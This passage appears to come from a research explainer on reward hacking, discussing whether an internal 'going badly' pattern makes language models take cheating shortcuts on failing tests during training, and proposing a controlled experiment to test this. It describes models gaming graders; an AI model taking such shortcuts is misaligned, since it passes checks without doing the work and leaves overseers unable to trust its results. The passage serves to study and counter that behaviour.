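None of these experiments shows that such patterns make shortcuts more common during training. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest how both explanations could be true. If a model tends to cheat when the "going badly" pattern is strong, and the grader rewards the result, training could strengthen the link between the pattern and cheating. Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation as a possible remedy.

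Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on the same hard tasks, with the same shortcuts and rewards, and weakening the pattern in half of them. They would need to check that weakening it didn't make the model worse at honest work or at noticing failed tests. If shortcuts became common equally fast in both groups, the reward for taking them would be enough to explain the increase. If they became common more slowly where the pattern was weaker, something like pressure would matter during training too.
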